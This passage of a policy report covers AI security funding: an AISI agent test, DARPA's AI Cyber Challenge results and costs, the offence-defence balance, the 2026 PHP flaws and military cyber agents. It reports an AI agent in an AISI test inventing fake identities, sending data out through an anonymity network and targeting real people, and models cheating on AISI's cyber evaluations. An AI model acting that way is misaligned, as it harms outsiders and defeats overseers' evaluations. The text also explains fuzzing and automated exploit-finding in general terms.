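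This finding bears more directly on loss of control than anything the grant programmes have produced. It does little to speed up AI, because knowing that an agent invented fake identities does not help anyone build a better model. But the test put outsiders at risk, and AISI noticed the behaviour only three days after it began, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. A government that pays for tests of dangerous abilities has to count accidents like this against them.

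AISI will now require a specific justification before giving agents internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that the intended solution works. It also plans a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

The incident report mentions no change that Anthropic or OpenAI made to a model, safeguard or release because of the findings, only that both companies were working with AISI to investigate. They may well have made changes since, but both had also reported incidents of their own, so it would be hard to tell which changes were due to AISI. The companies' reports also suggest that this kind of behaviour would have become public without a state evaluator, although AISI could compare several companies' models in the same test and had no product to protect.

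In the October Budget, the British government promised £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, Professional Security reported. By then, AISI was already testing the next generation of models, according to WAM.

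## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and has an unusually full public record. Teams competed to build the best *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help.

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. The competing programs found, exploited and patched flaws automatically, but only in simplified software on a controlled test network, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by the team that won the later contest. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA switched to real open-source software of the kind hospitals and power companies depend on. It also gave the teams large language models, which nobody had in 2016.

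### From a crash to a patch

Suppose a hospital's software reads medical scan files. Each file gives the length of the patient's name, and the software copies that many characters into a space that holds 64. If the length given is 500, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The software may then crash or run commands that an attacker hid in the file.

The usual way to find such a flaw automatically is *fuzzing*. A fuzzer repeatedly makes random changes to a normal file and runs the software on the result. It keeps the files that reach new parts of the code and changes those further. A short piece of code called a harness feeds each file to the part of the software under test, and another tool reports when the software accesses memory it should not. Sooner or later the fuzzer will probably put a large number in the length field and crash the software. The file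 that causes the crash is a *proof of vulnerability*, because anyone can run the software on it and see the flaw.

Fuzzing works badly when a file has to meet exact conditions. If the patient's name is compressed, almost any random change spoils the compression, and the software rejects the file before reaching the faulty line. A language model can read the code, recognize the compression and write a short script that compresses a 500-character name correctly. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the competition, describes systems that used such scripts to get past compressed data, encoded web addresses and complicated document formats.

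Six of the seven finalists used language models to write starting files for their fuzzers, and five built agents that tried to construct a proof directly. Some agents first found an input that reached the suspicious line, then changed it until the software crashed. The teams that built such agents also passed their failed attempts to the fuzzers, since a file that almost works may need only a few random changes.

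To write a patch, an agent reads the crash report, searches the source code for the cause and drafts a change. The system rebuilds the software, checks that the input that caused the crash no longer does so, and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the agent receives the error and tries again.

These checks do not guarantee a good patch. In the hospital example, the software should refuse only names that do not fit in the space, but an agent might make it refuse every name longer than ten characters. This would stop the crash, and if the project's tests used only short names, the patch would pass, even though the software would then reject many patients' names.

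### The rules and the seven systems

The organizers narrowed 42 entrants to seven finalists at a semifinal in August 2024. A year later, the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours in the final, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The teams could not intervene once their systems had started, so a single failure could stop a system permanently, as *PatchIsland* (2026) points out.

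The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. The organizers wrote most of the flaws, basing them on old ones, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. The systems had to search a whole project in a third of the challenges and check a recent change to the code in the rest.

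The organizers also supplied the harnesses and did not score five challenges that lacked them. The systems were therefore autonomous only after people had done some of the preparation. A maintainer whose project has no harness would have to write one or find a tool to do it.

A proof of vulnerability earned one or two points, and a patch earned three to six. Teams also got up to a point for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. They could gain up to seven points by correctly linking the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw, and lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Points for most submissions fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

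DARPA also reduced a team's points on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. A team lost 6 per cent if half were correct, 13 per cent if 40 per cent were correct, and almost nothing if 90 per cent were. These figures fit a multiplier of

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of correct submissions. For r = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94. Teams could therefore afford some mistakes but not a flood of bad patches. An attacker needs only the proof, so by paying more for patches DARPA gave the teams a reason to work on the part that mainly helps defenders.

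| Team | Main approach | Score | Spent on language models | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods, with eight patching agents | 392.8 | $29,400 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Small, fixed steps with mid-priced models | 219.4 | $21,100 | $39,600 |
| Theori | Agents in charge of most steps | 210.7 | $11,500 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Simple design with 23 language-model strategies | 153.7 | $12,200 | $75,400 |
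| Shellphish | 53 components covering many techniques | 135.9 | $2,900 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly traditional fuzzing and program analysis | 105.0 | $1,100 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Several language models in parallel or as backups | 9.6 | $600 | $7,800 |

The figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition's database and all seven systems' code. But they are not independent. Many belonged to Team Atlanta, and others came from two more finalist teams and the company that organized the contest. The research also received money from a government sponsor and Team Atlanta.

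### What the final produced

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports these as 77 and 61 per cent of the planted flaws, while DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports 86 and 68 per cent. The lower percentages use DARPA's original total of 70 planted flaws in the final, and the higher ones use its corrected total of 63.

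DARPA's corrected announcement also wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. It is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched. The teams patched 43 of the 54 they identified, or about 80 per cent. These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so anyone running only one system should expect less.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, six in C code and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one project had found and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. The teams produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java, including three for flaws they had not proved, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Andrew Carney, who managed the programme.

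Later counts of the real flaws are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25, of which the teams patched 12. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that helped with the contest, counts 27 confirmed flaws. Counts can differ because several crashes may have one cause and maintainers need time to check reports.

The list also shows roughly how serious the flaws were. Of the 15 in Java, 14 made the software run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested operations. An attacker can usually exploit such flaws only to crash a program, which can be serious in a hospital but does not give the attacker control of the program. The ten in C included memory overflows in curl and Wireshark, and flaws of that type can sometimes let an attacker take control. If DARPA's August count is right, the systems had patched none of the real flaws in C, the language in which flaws tend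 to be most dangerous.

The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and Carney put the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement about a warning or a correct link between them, so $152 is not the price of repairing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies some 2,360 successful tasks, far more than the number of flaws. Duplicates may explain much of the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

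Dividing the $359,000 by the 54 flaws the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 each. This overestimates what a user would pay, because seven systems were doing the same work. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and correctly linked 34 patches to proofs, or about $3,000 per patch. That could still be cheap compared with an expert's time. DARPA compares its $152 with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But those rewards cover people's work as well as their computers, while the $152 leaves out the two years the teams spent building their systems.

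### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, mainly because its system kept running. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until about then but scored few points afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their systems ran out of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered.

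Smaller faults also lost teams points. The 42-b3yond-6ug team had the second-best score for finding flaws, but it lost most of its patch points because of a fault in how its system submitted patches. Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge from one Java project without anyone noticing. The team's leader, Taesoo Kim, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that the team had found a serious fault six hours before the system was due.

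Accuracy penalties put Trail of Bits in second place, ahead of Theori. Only 32 per cent of Theori's patches were correct, and the penalty lowered its score by 16.3 points. Without penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about seven points.

The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which techniques work best. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was combining techniques into a system that runs reliably. Many of them were on the winning team, and the conclusion reflects well on that team, but the other teams' accounts of their failures support it. Money was probably not the main constraint, since five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their language-model credits.

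### Better engineering or better models

In the semifinal, the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37 per cent) and patched 15 (25 per cent), taking an average of two hours per patch. In the final a year later, they found 86 per cent and patched 68 per cent, and the average patch took well under half as long. The case for or against public funding depends partly on how much of this improvement came from the teams' work and how much from better models that AI companies had released in the meantime. Each finalist's three most-used models included at least one released after the semifinal.

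The rules had changed too. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had found its own proof, which disadvantaged teams that were better at repair. The final dropped this rule and gave teams larger budgets and more control over their computers. It also used projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that fuzzes open-source software, so teams needed less work to get each one running. But it drew on 24 projects instead of five, which probably made it harder.

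The clearest test would be to run the 2024 systems with the 2025 models and the 2025 systems with the 2024 models, but nobody seems to have published one. Zhang and colleagues considered it too expensive even to compare the finalists' techniques on a single platform, but they did test how well simpler tools would have done.

Ordinary fuzzers run in parallel could find roughly half of the planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 that these fuzzers missed. Language models were probably the main reason, because the Fuzzing Brain team added almost nothing else to ordinary fuzzing and still found several of the 22. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the systems had to check only a recent change, so the models were most useful when the rough location of the flaw was known.

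Traditional methods still worked well. The 42-b3yond-6ug team came second at finding flaws and spent just $1,100 on language models, which it used only for supporting tasks such as writing starting files.

For patching, the researchers tested Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code and one of Team Atlanta's eight patching agents. They ran each agent three times and counted a flaw as patched if any attempt worked. Claude Code patched 33 of the 63 flaws and the Atlanta agent patched 31. Together they patched 36 different flaws. The seven competing systems patched 27 of those 36, plus 16 that neither agent could.

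A general coding agent could therefore have done a large part of the patching without the rest of a cyber reasoning system. But the comparison somewhat favours the simpler tools, because they worked under laboratory conditions while the competing systems had to find the flaws themselves and handle dozens of challenges at once. For example, Team Atlanta limited its system to 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark took up most of that time.

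The teams' engineering seems to have helped most with avoiding bad patches. Among patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers found that 20 of 53 by Claude Code and 26 of 57 by the Atlanta agent were wrong. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Others put a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself, or repaired the line that crashed without fixing the underlying mistake.

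By comparison, 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 per cent of Trail of Bits' were correct. The more accurate systems typically tested a patch against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired software again, or had a language model work out why earlier attempts had failed. Shellphish fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, and all its patches were correct, although it submitted fewer. The teams' percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of flaws. If a hospital's supplier installed 100 patches from Team Atlanta's winning system without reading them, about 16 would be wrong.

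### What public money added

The competition depended on technology from private companies. DARPA says Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in language-model credits and gave technical support, while Microsoft provided expertise and, for the semifinal, cloud computing. All seven teams relied on the companies' commercial models. Only one team used a language model it had trained further itself, and it did so only to help its patching agents find relevant code.

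The US government paid for the prizes, the test and the organization. The top three teams received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the government, joined in March 2024 and committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the tools into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. OpenSSF gives the full prize pool as $30.5 million. That is more than $1 million for each of the 27 real flaws OpenSSF counts, so the spending makes sense only if the tools, the evidence or the people the challenge trained are useful later.

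Public money probably made the most difference to who can use the results. Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes. Security companies would normally sell a good tool, and they have little reason to publish the finding that a tool makes many bad patches. DARPA's rules let outsiders read the code of all the finalists' systems and learn why the losing ones failed.

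The contest may also have changed what specialists thought was worth building. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office that ran it, said many competitors had at first expected traditional analysis tools to win. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who was on the winning team in 2016, called the new results "a massive shift in what I think is possible". Both had reasons to praise the competition, but the teams did build language models into their systems, and those systems found flaws that fuzzing missed.

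It is harder to argue that automated patching would have arrived much later without DARPA. Zhang and colleagues write that by early 2026, less than a year after the final, general models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were showing "striking performance" at finding and repairing flaws. They think the competition's methods are still useful, because language models make things up and can give different answers to the same question, while a fuzzer or a test gives firm evidence. But better models may also allow simpler systems, which would soon make some of what the teams built unnecessary.

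The competition seems to have done little directly to advance general AI capabilities. The teams mostly wrote software that gives existing models tools and checks their work, and none built a more capable general model. The test material could matter more, because each planted flaw is a hard programming problem and much of the answer can be checked automatically, which is also what AI companies need for training. If they trained on it, their models could get better at programming in general as well as at security. That effect would be tiny if the companies already had plenty of similar problems. DARPA had also still not officially released all the competition data when Zhang and colleagues wrote their study.

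### The tools since the final

By September 2025 all seven teams had released their systems, and Fisher said on DARPA's podcast that people could "just go download and start using this". But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams, because each was tied to cloud infrastructure that DARPA had set up for the competition and had since been shut down. Trail of Bits had also released a version of its system that runs on a laptop, so at least one team had produced something for ordinary users.

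Chin and colleagues, a group from Georgia Tech and Microsoft that includes members of Team Atlanta, built a framework that lets people run and combine the systems' techniques on their own computers and limit spending. They moved the winning system to it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them high-severity. The open release made this possible, but it took another research project to make the released code runnable for others.

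The Fuzzing Brain team's system has found more, with 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects according to OpenSSF. Newer language models may explain part of this, since a team can improve such a system by replacing only the model. OpenSSF has also set up a working group to host and develop cyber reasoning systems, aiming to give maintainers cheap, automated security tools. Many maintainers are volunteers who could not spend even a few thousand dollars on a patch.

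Zhang and colleagues expect adoption to take time. Maintainers need tools that run on one machine, a way to pay for language models, and a routine for turning an automated report into a patch they will accept. The last may be the hardest, because someone has to read the patches to catch those that pass every test but are still wrong.

DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to get their tools into software that critical infrastructure uses. They pay in increments of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. Unlike the main prizes, this money rewards actual use. The sums are small compared with the $8.5 million for the top three places, although a team that gets its tool into a widely used project could also attract paying customers. Representatives of the three winning teams told CyberScoop that they planned to put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways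 to commercialize their systems.

Hospitals still have much work to do after someone writes a patch. Jim O'Neill, then deputy US health secretary, said at the final that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals cannot easily switch off their equipment, and much of it is old and specialized. At that pace, writing a patch in 45 minutes instead of a month protects patients only slightly sooner.

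Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers could adapt the published designs to produce working attacks, or use the proofs of real flaws before users have installed the patches. The organizers therefore report each flaw privately to the maintainers and withhold the details until there is a fix or 90 days pass. That limit is far shorter than the 491 days O'Neill gave for health care.

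## Whether AI that finds software flaws helps defenders more than attackers

The systems in DARPA's contest had to find flaws before they could patch them, and a tool that finds flaws is as useful to a criminal as to a hospital. Security researchers use the term *offence-defence balance* for whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. For AI that finds flaws, the balance depends partly on who gets the best models first, and at least as much on how quickly people fix the flaws they find.

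### Advantages on each side

A company that sells software has the source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program, which is harder to read. The company can scan each new version before release, so a flaw it catches never reaches a customer. If somebody finds a flaw later, one patch protects every customer who installs it. With good enough tools, defenders could in principle remove most of the serious flaws from a program and leave attackers little to find. Open-source projects have the same advantages, except that attackers can read their code too.

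But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixed, then target systems that haven't installed it. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two" because one attacker can create work for millions of defenders. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, told Otto that AI developers already had thousands of AI-found bugs that they lacked the capacity to check or patch. Both men now work for security companies, which tend to sell more when customers fear AI attacks.

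The optimists and pessimists could both be right about different periods. Scanning for flaws before release protects new software, but attackers gain most from the decades of old code already in use. Mandia's forecast covers only the near term.

### Why the repair rate matters

Suppose AI tools find 100 flaws a month in a country's most important software and people fix 60. These numbers are invented, and a flaw counts as fixed only when the people who run the software have installed the patch. The backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year. If people then fix 110 a month, the backlog shrinks by ten a month and takes four years to clear. If a better tool finds 200 flaws a month and people still fix only 60, the backlog grows by 140 a month.

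A growing backlog of unfixed flaws does not by itself make anyone less safe, because the flaws were in the software before anyone found them. But finding a flaw without fixing it raises the risk if it makes attackers more likely to learn about the flaw, as happens when a report leaks or someone steals the list.

Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw by themselves within a year. A researcher finds it first and tells the maintainers and several large customers, which creates a 10 per cent chance per year that the information leaks to attackers. If nobody fixes the flaw, the chance that attackers learn of it within the year rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent. If everyone installs a patch within a month, the chance that attackers learn of it before then is about 1.3 per cent. With these numbers, finding the flaw makes people safer only if everyone installs the patch within about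 four months.

Better AI for attackers strengthens the case for giving defenders AI that finds software flaws. If attackers had a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw by themselves, the search would lower the risk even if the repair took ten months, although a repair that slow would still waste most of the benefit.

A discovery by the US National Security Agency (NSA) ended up helping attackers. The agency developed an attack tool called EternalBlue, and after it leaked in 2017, attackers used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

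### How quickly AI is improving at attacks

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

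The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates models by the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. The estimates are much less certain for the newest models, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do. The estimates could also be too high, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

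AISI also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI says these results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to its tests.

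Models have continued to improve since. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on the test, so this is weaker evidence than a government result.

Companies can restrict who uses their best models, but anyone can download an open model and run it without supervision. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at about four to seven months, defenders with early access to a closed model have that long to fix the flaws it finds before attackers can download a similar model. That would be enough for most industries but far too little for health care, which takes an average of 491 days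 to patch a flaw. AISI warns that the gap may not predict how soon open models will match the latest jump in ability.

There is no equivalent measurement of how quickly defence is improving. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found no widely accepted way to assess the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) concludes that AI magnifies attacks and also expands what defenders can do, but does not say which effect is larger.

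The number of undiscovered flaws may matter less than it seems, and installing old patches may still do more good against most attackers than discovering new flaws. GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026, and reportedly got into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise found that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking people, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

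### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites. Two flaws in it could let an attacker control a web server without a password, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). Defenders found both flaws before any known attacker did, but they had missed an earlier chance to fix one of them.

Public money had helped create that chance. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, paid for an outside audit of PHP, according to the PHP Foundation (2026), a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. The auditors' report, *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), dates its first version to September 2024. A developer fixing the problems they had found then noticed signs of one of the two flaws, according to @IT's Japanese article *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*.

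The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody had shown how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who knew that part of PHP well were busy. Work on a fix stopped and started for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has only one full-time employee.

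The PHP team had noticed the problem without AI, but fixed it only after AI helped produce a working demonstration of an attack. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) says that fixing the problem then became the foundation's top priority. The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after the two reports.

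The same demonstration then helped attackers, because Calif accidentally published a video of it before the patch was ready. According to the PHP Foundation, the security company Chainguard also released software containing the fix several hours early, so attackers could study the fix before almost everyone else had it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. Agencies in Australia, Finland and the Netherlands were among those that shut down sites, and the NSA told organizations to patch immediately or disconnect, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026). People temporarily lost access to public services, but the shutdowns were precautions and do not show that attackers had got in.

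Reports conflict on whether any attacker succeeded. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) cited experts who said that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that on the same day the security company watchTowr said it had seen attempts but no successes. Eastern Eye later reported that there were still no known successes. "Exploitation" in the early reports may have meant only attempts. However, Japan's cyber-response centre warned that a server without traces of an attack is not necessarily safe.

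Many servers are still at risk. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Another analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that PHP's developers no longer support, though not all of these are necessarily vulnerable. The developers also published fixes for three unsupported versions, which is unusual, but server owners still have to install them. Owners who patched quickly are safer than they were in July, but attackers now know what to look for on servers that are never patched.

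The security team left the repair of a third, related flaw to a routine release because the flaw requires a very unlikely combination of settings, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. Since July the team has published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Sorting reports takes time, so AI that produces plausible but wrong ones can lower the repair rate.

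### The disclosures and outages that followed

PHP was one of several emergencies that week. A researcher reported that an Indian company had issued dangerously short encryption keys, the software company GitLab patched a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and Oracle fixed a serious flaw in the programming language Java. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* says AI probably helped with these discoveries too, but the evidence is much weaker than for PHP. In November a start-up announced another critical flaw affecting Java.

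The number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Microsoft patched a record 622 flaws in its July release, then 1,413 in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

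These totals are a poor measure of danger. Software makers often announce a flaw on the day they publish the patch, so disclosures can reach a record in a month when repairs do too. Cisco Talos titled its October review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation", and the security company Dataminr has questioned whether there is a matching rise in break-ins. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. But that is one person's view of one large project, and Java's new flaw came a week later.

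Faster patching has its own risks. In mid-November, several large organizations had outages within days of each other, and many people suspected rushed patches were to blame. Mother Jones reported that only one of those outages, at the NSA, had been explicitly and publicly linked to AI. The table also includes the October shutdowns for comparison.

| Disruption | Public explanation | Established link to AI |
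|---|---|---|
| Websites offline in October | Operators were waiting for the PHP patch or installing it | Yes, because researchers used AI to find the flaws |
| NSA internal communications | Staff were installing patches for a flaw from October | Yes, because AI helped a great deal in finding the flaw |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Routers flooded its systems with data, for unknown reasons | No |
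| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | No |
| Microsoft | A problem during an earlier network upgrade | No, and Microsoft denies one |

In both cases with an established link, defenders interrupted their own services to protect them. Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on pressure to patch many systems at once, and further investigation may prove him right about some of them. Until then, the outages are weak evidence against AI that finds flaws. The NSA outage does show that repairs can fail even at an agency with many specialists, and the winning system in the AI Cyber Challenge got about one in six patches wrong. Organizations therefore have to test patches before installing them, which limits how much AI can speed up repairs.

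### The same agents for defence and attack

Armies can use the same set of AI agents for both defense and attack. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said the command was using agents in missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", according to MeriTalk (2026). The command set up a team in April to build agents for a few jobs, including data engineer and exploitation analyst. It has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents.

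Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued that the Army had to adopt the technology because "bad actors might seek to do harm" with it whatever the United States does. In his view, American defenders and operators therefore need it too, and have to stay ahead. This is the British ministers' argument applied to the military, and it is fairly convincing for defence, since attackers already have access to capable models.

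The argument is weaker as a reason to hurry. Pugh said the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", but an agent that goes wrong on a military network could itself do a lot of damage. Eubank said that people still check all the agents' work. The command trains the agents in an isolated environment, then gradually lets them do more as they prove reliable. He said in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) that none had strayed yet. That is the command's own account, and the agents still have narrow roles. AISI's agents had internet access and much more freedom when they targeted real people during a test.

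The Army also wants to respond to intruders faster than people can. Its Project Griffin will pay for agents that detect intruders and act against them on their own, within limits that people set. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army planned to choose two. One of the 16 policy options in GAO's November assessment would require a person to authorize consequential actions by AI. A strict version of that rule would slow Griffin's agents down. A looser one could let an agent isolate a suspicious computer but require approval before it shuts down a base's whole network.

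Governments may also want to use software flaws in attacks. A flaw works against an opponent only until the opponent patches it, so a government has a reason to keep it secret, even though its own hospitals may run the same software. If it does, finding the flaw doesn't help get it fixed. Officials who count money for flaw-finding AI agents as defensive spending should say how many of the flaws the agents find will be reported to the software's maintainers.

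### What public money should pay for

Private companies are already finding more flaws than maintainers can handle, so general searches of popular software are probably a poor use of public money. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the PHP problem. OpenAI wrote that "discovery alone does not protect users" when it announced *Patch the Planet* (2026), a scheme with Trail of Bits that helps open-source maintainers check reports and write patches.

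Government-funded searches for software flaws make more sense in systems that companies cannot examine. Britain's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to examine government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential problems. The new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will examine critical infrastructure, could find flaws that no AI company has permission to search for, but the owners will have to repair them. *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) argues that the British schemes' success depends on execution as well as technology. If a small water company has one engineer to repair 50 flaws, the centre should probably pay for a second engineer before buying a better scanner.

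The shortfall in private funding is also clearest for repair. Some of the world's richest companies use PHP, and each can do so free whether or not it contributes. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has asked companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security. The foundation has also received a grant for security work from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source software, but volunteers still did much of the patching in October. A government could pay developers to repair what its audits find, check incoming reports and test patches. Money alone might not have fixed the PHP flaw in 2024, because the team also could not agree on a solution. The foundation now plans to allow majority votes and involve its leaders earlier in hard cases.

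The United States may soon weaken part of its system for fixing software flaws. In the spring the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from programmes at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal agency for civilian cyber defence. The agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the administration took office, and its head of vulnerability response was leaving in October. Congress has not decided on the cut, and CISA's current funding runs out in December. Some of its programmes may have little to do with patching, so the effect would depend on which ones lose money. Still, it seems unwise to lose the people who help organizations respond to flaws in a year when disclosures have doubled.

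Some systems will remain unpatched however much governments spend. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes agents that could help protect these systems by detecting and responding to attacks. Over the five-year British programme, the NCSC provides the central platform and data, while companies build the defensive tools. The first phase includes a £25 million fund for British innovation, and Stan reported that a minister defended the wider cyber spending by saying Britain could not rely entirely on overseas technology. Part of the money therefore serves industrial policy. James Mackay of MetaCompliance told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight.

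Replacing old code would leave fewer flaws to find. Much of the software that other programs depend on is written in "memory-unsafe" languages, in which a small mistake can let a program overwrite data it should not touch. A newer language can prevent many of these mistakes automatically. Stamos thinks memory-unsafe code may never be secure against AI that is very good at finding bugs, and that people may have to rebuild the software everyone relies on. "And nobody is doing that," he said in March. In the backlog example, if replacement cut new discoveries from 100 a month to 50, the same 60 repairs would shrink the backlog.

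AI can also help people check old code more thoroughly. In October Anthropic said it had examined more than 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, the mathematical proof method behind ARIA's programme. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that it found bugs missed by trillions of ordinary tests. New code can also contain mistakes, and replacing old code completely may take years. A rebuilt shared library is a public good, so this work could need public money even more than patching does. Governments could start with the unsupported systems they run themselves.

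## Whether the sums are large enough to matter

Supporters and critics of these programmes both assume that the money affects safety or capabilities. A third view is that governments spend too little, or aim the money too badly, to affect either much. Few people hold this view without qualification. Most who call the sums too small want governments to spend more, which assumes that larger sums would work.

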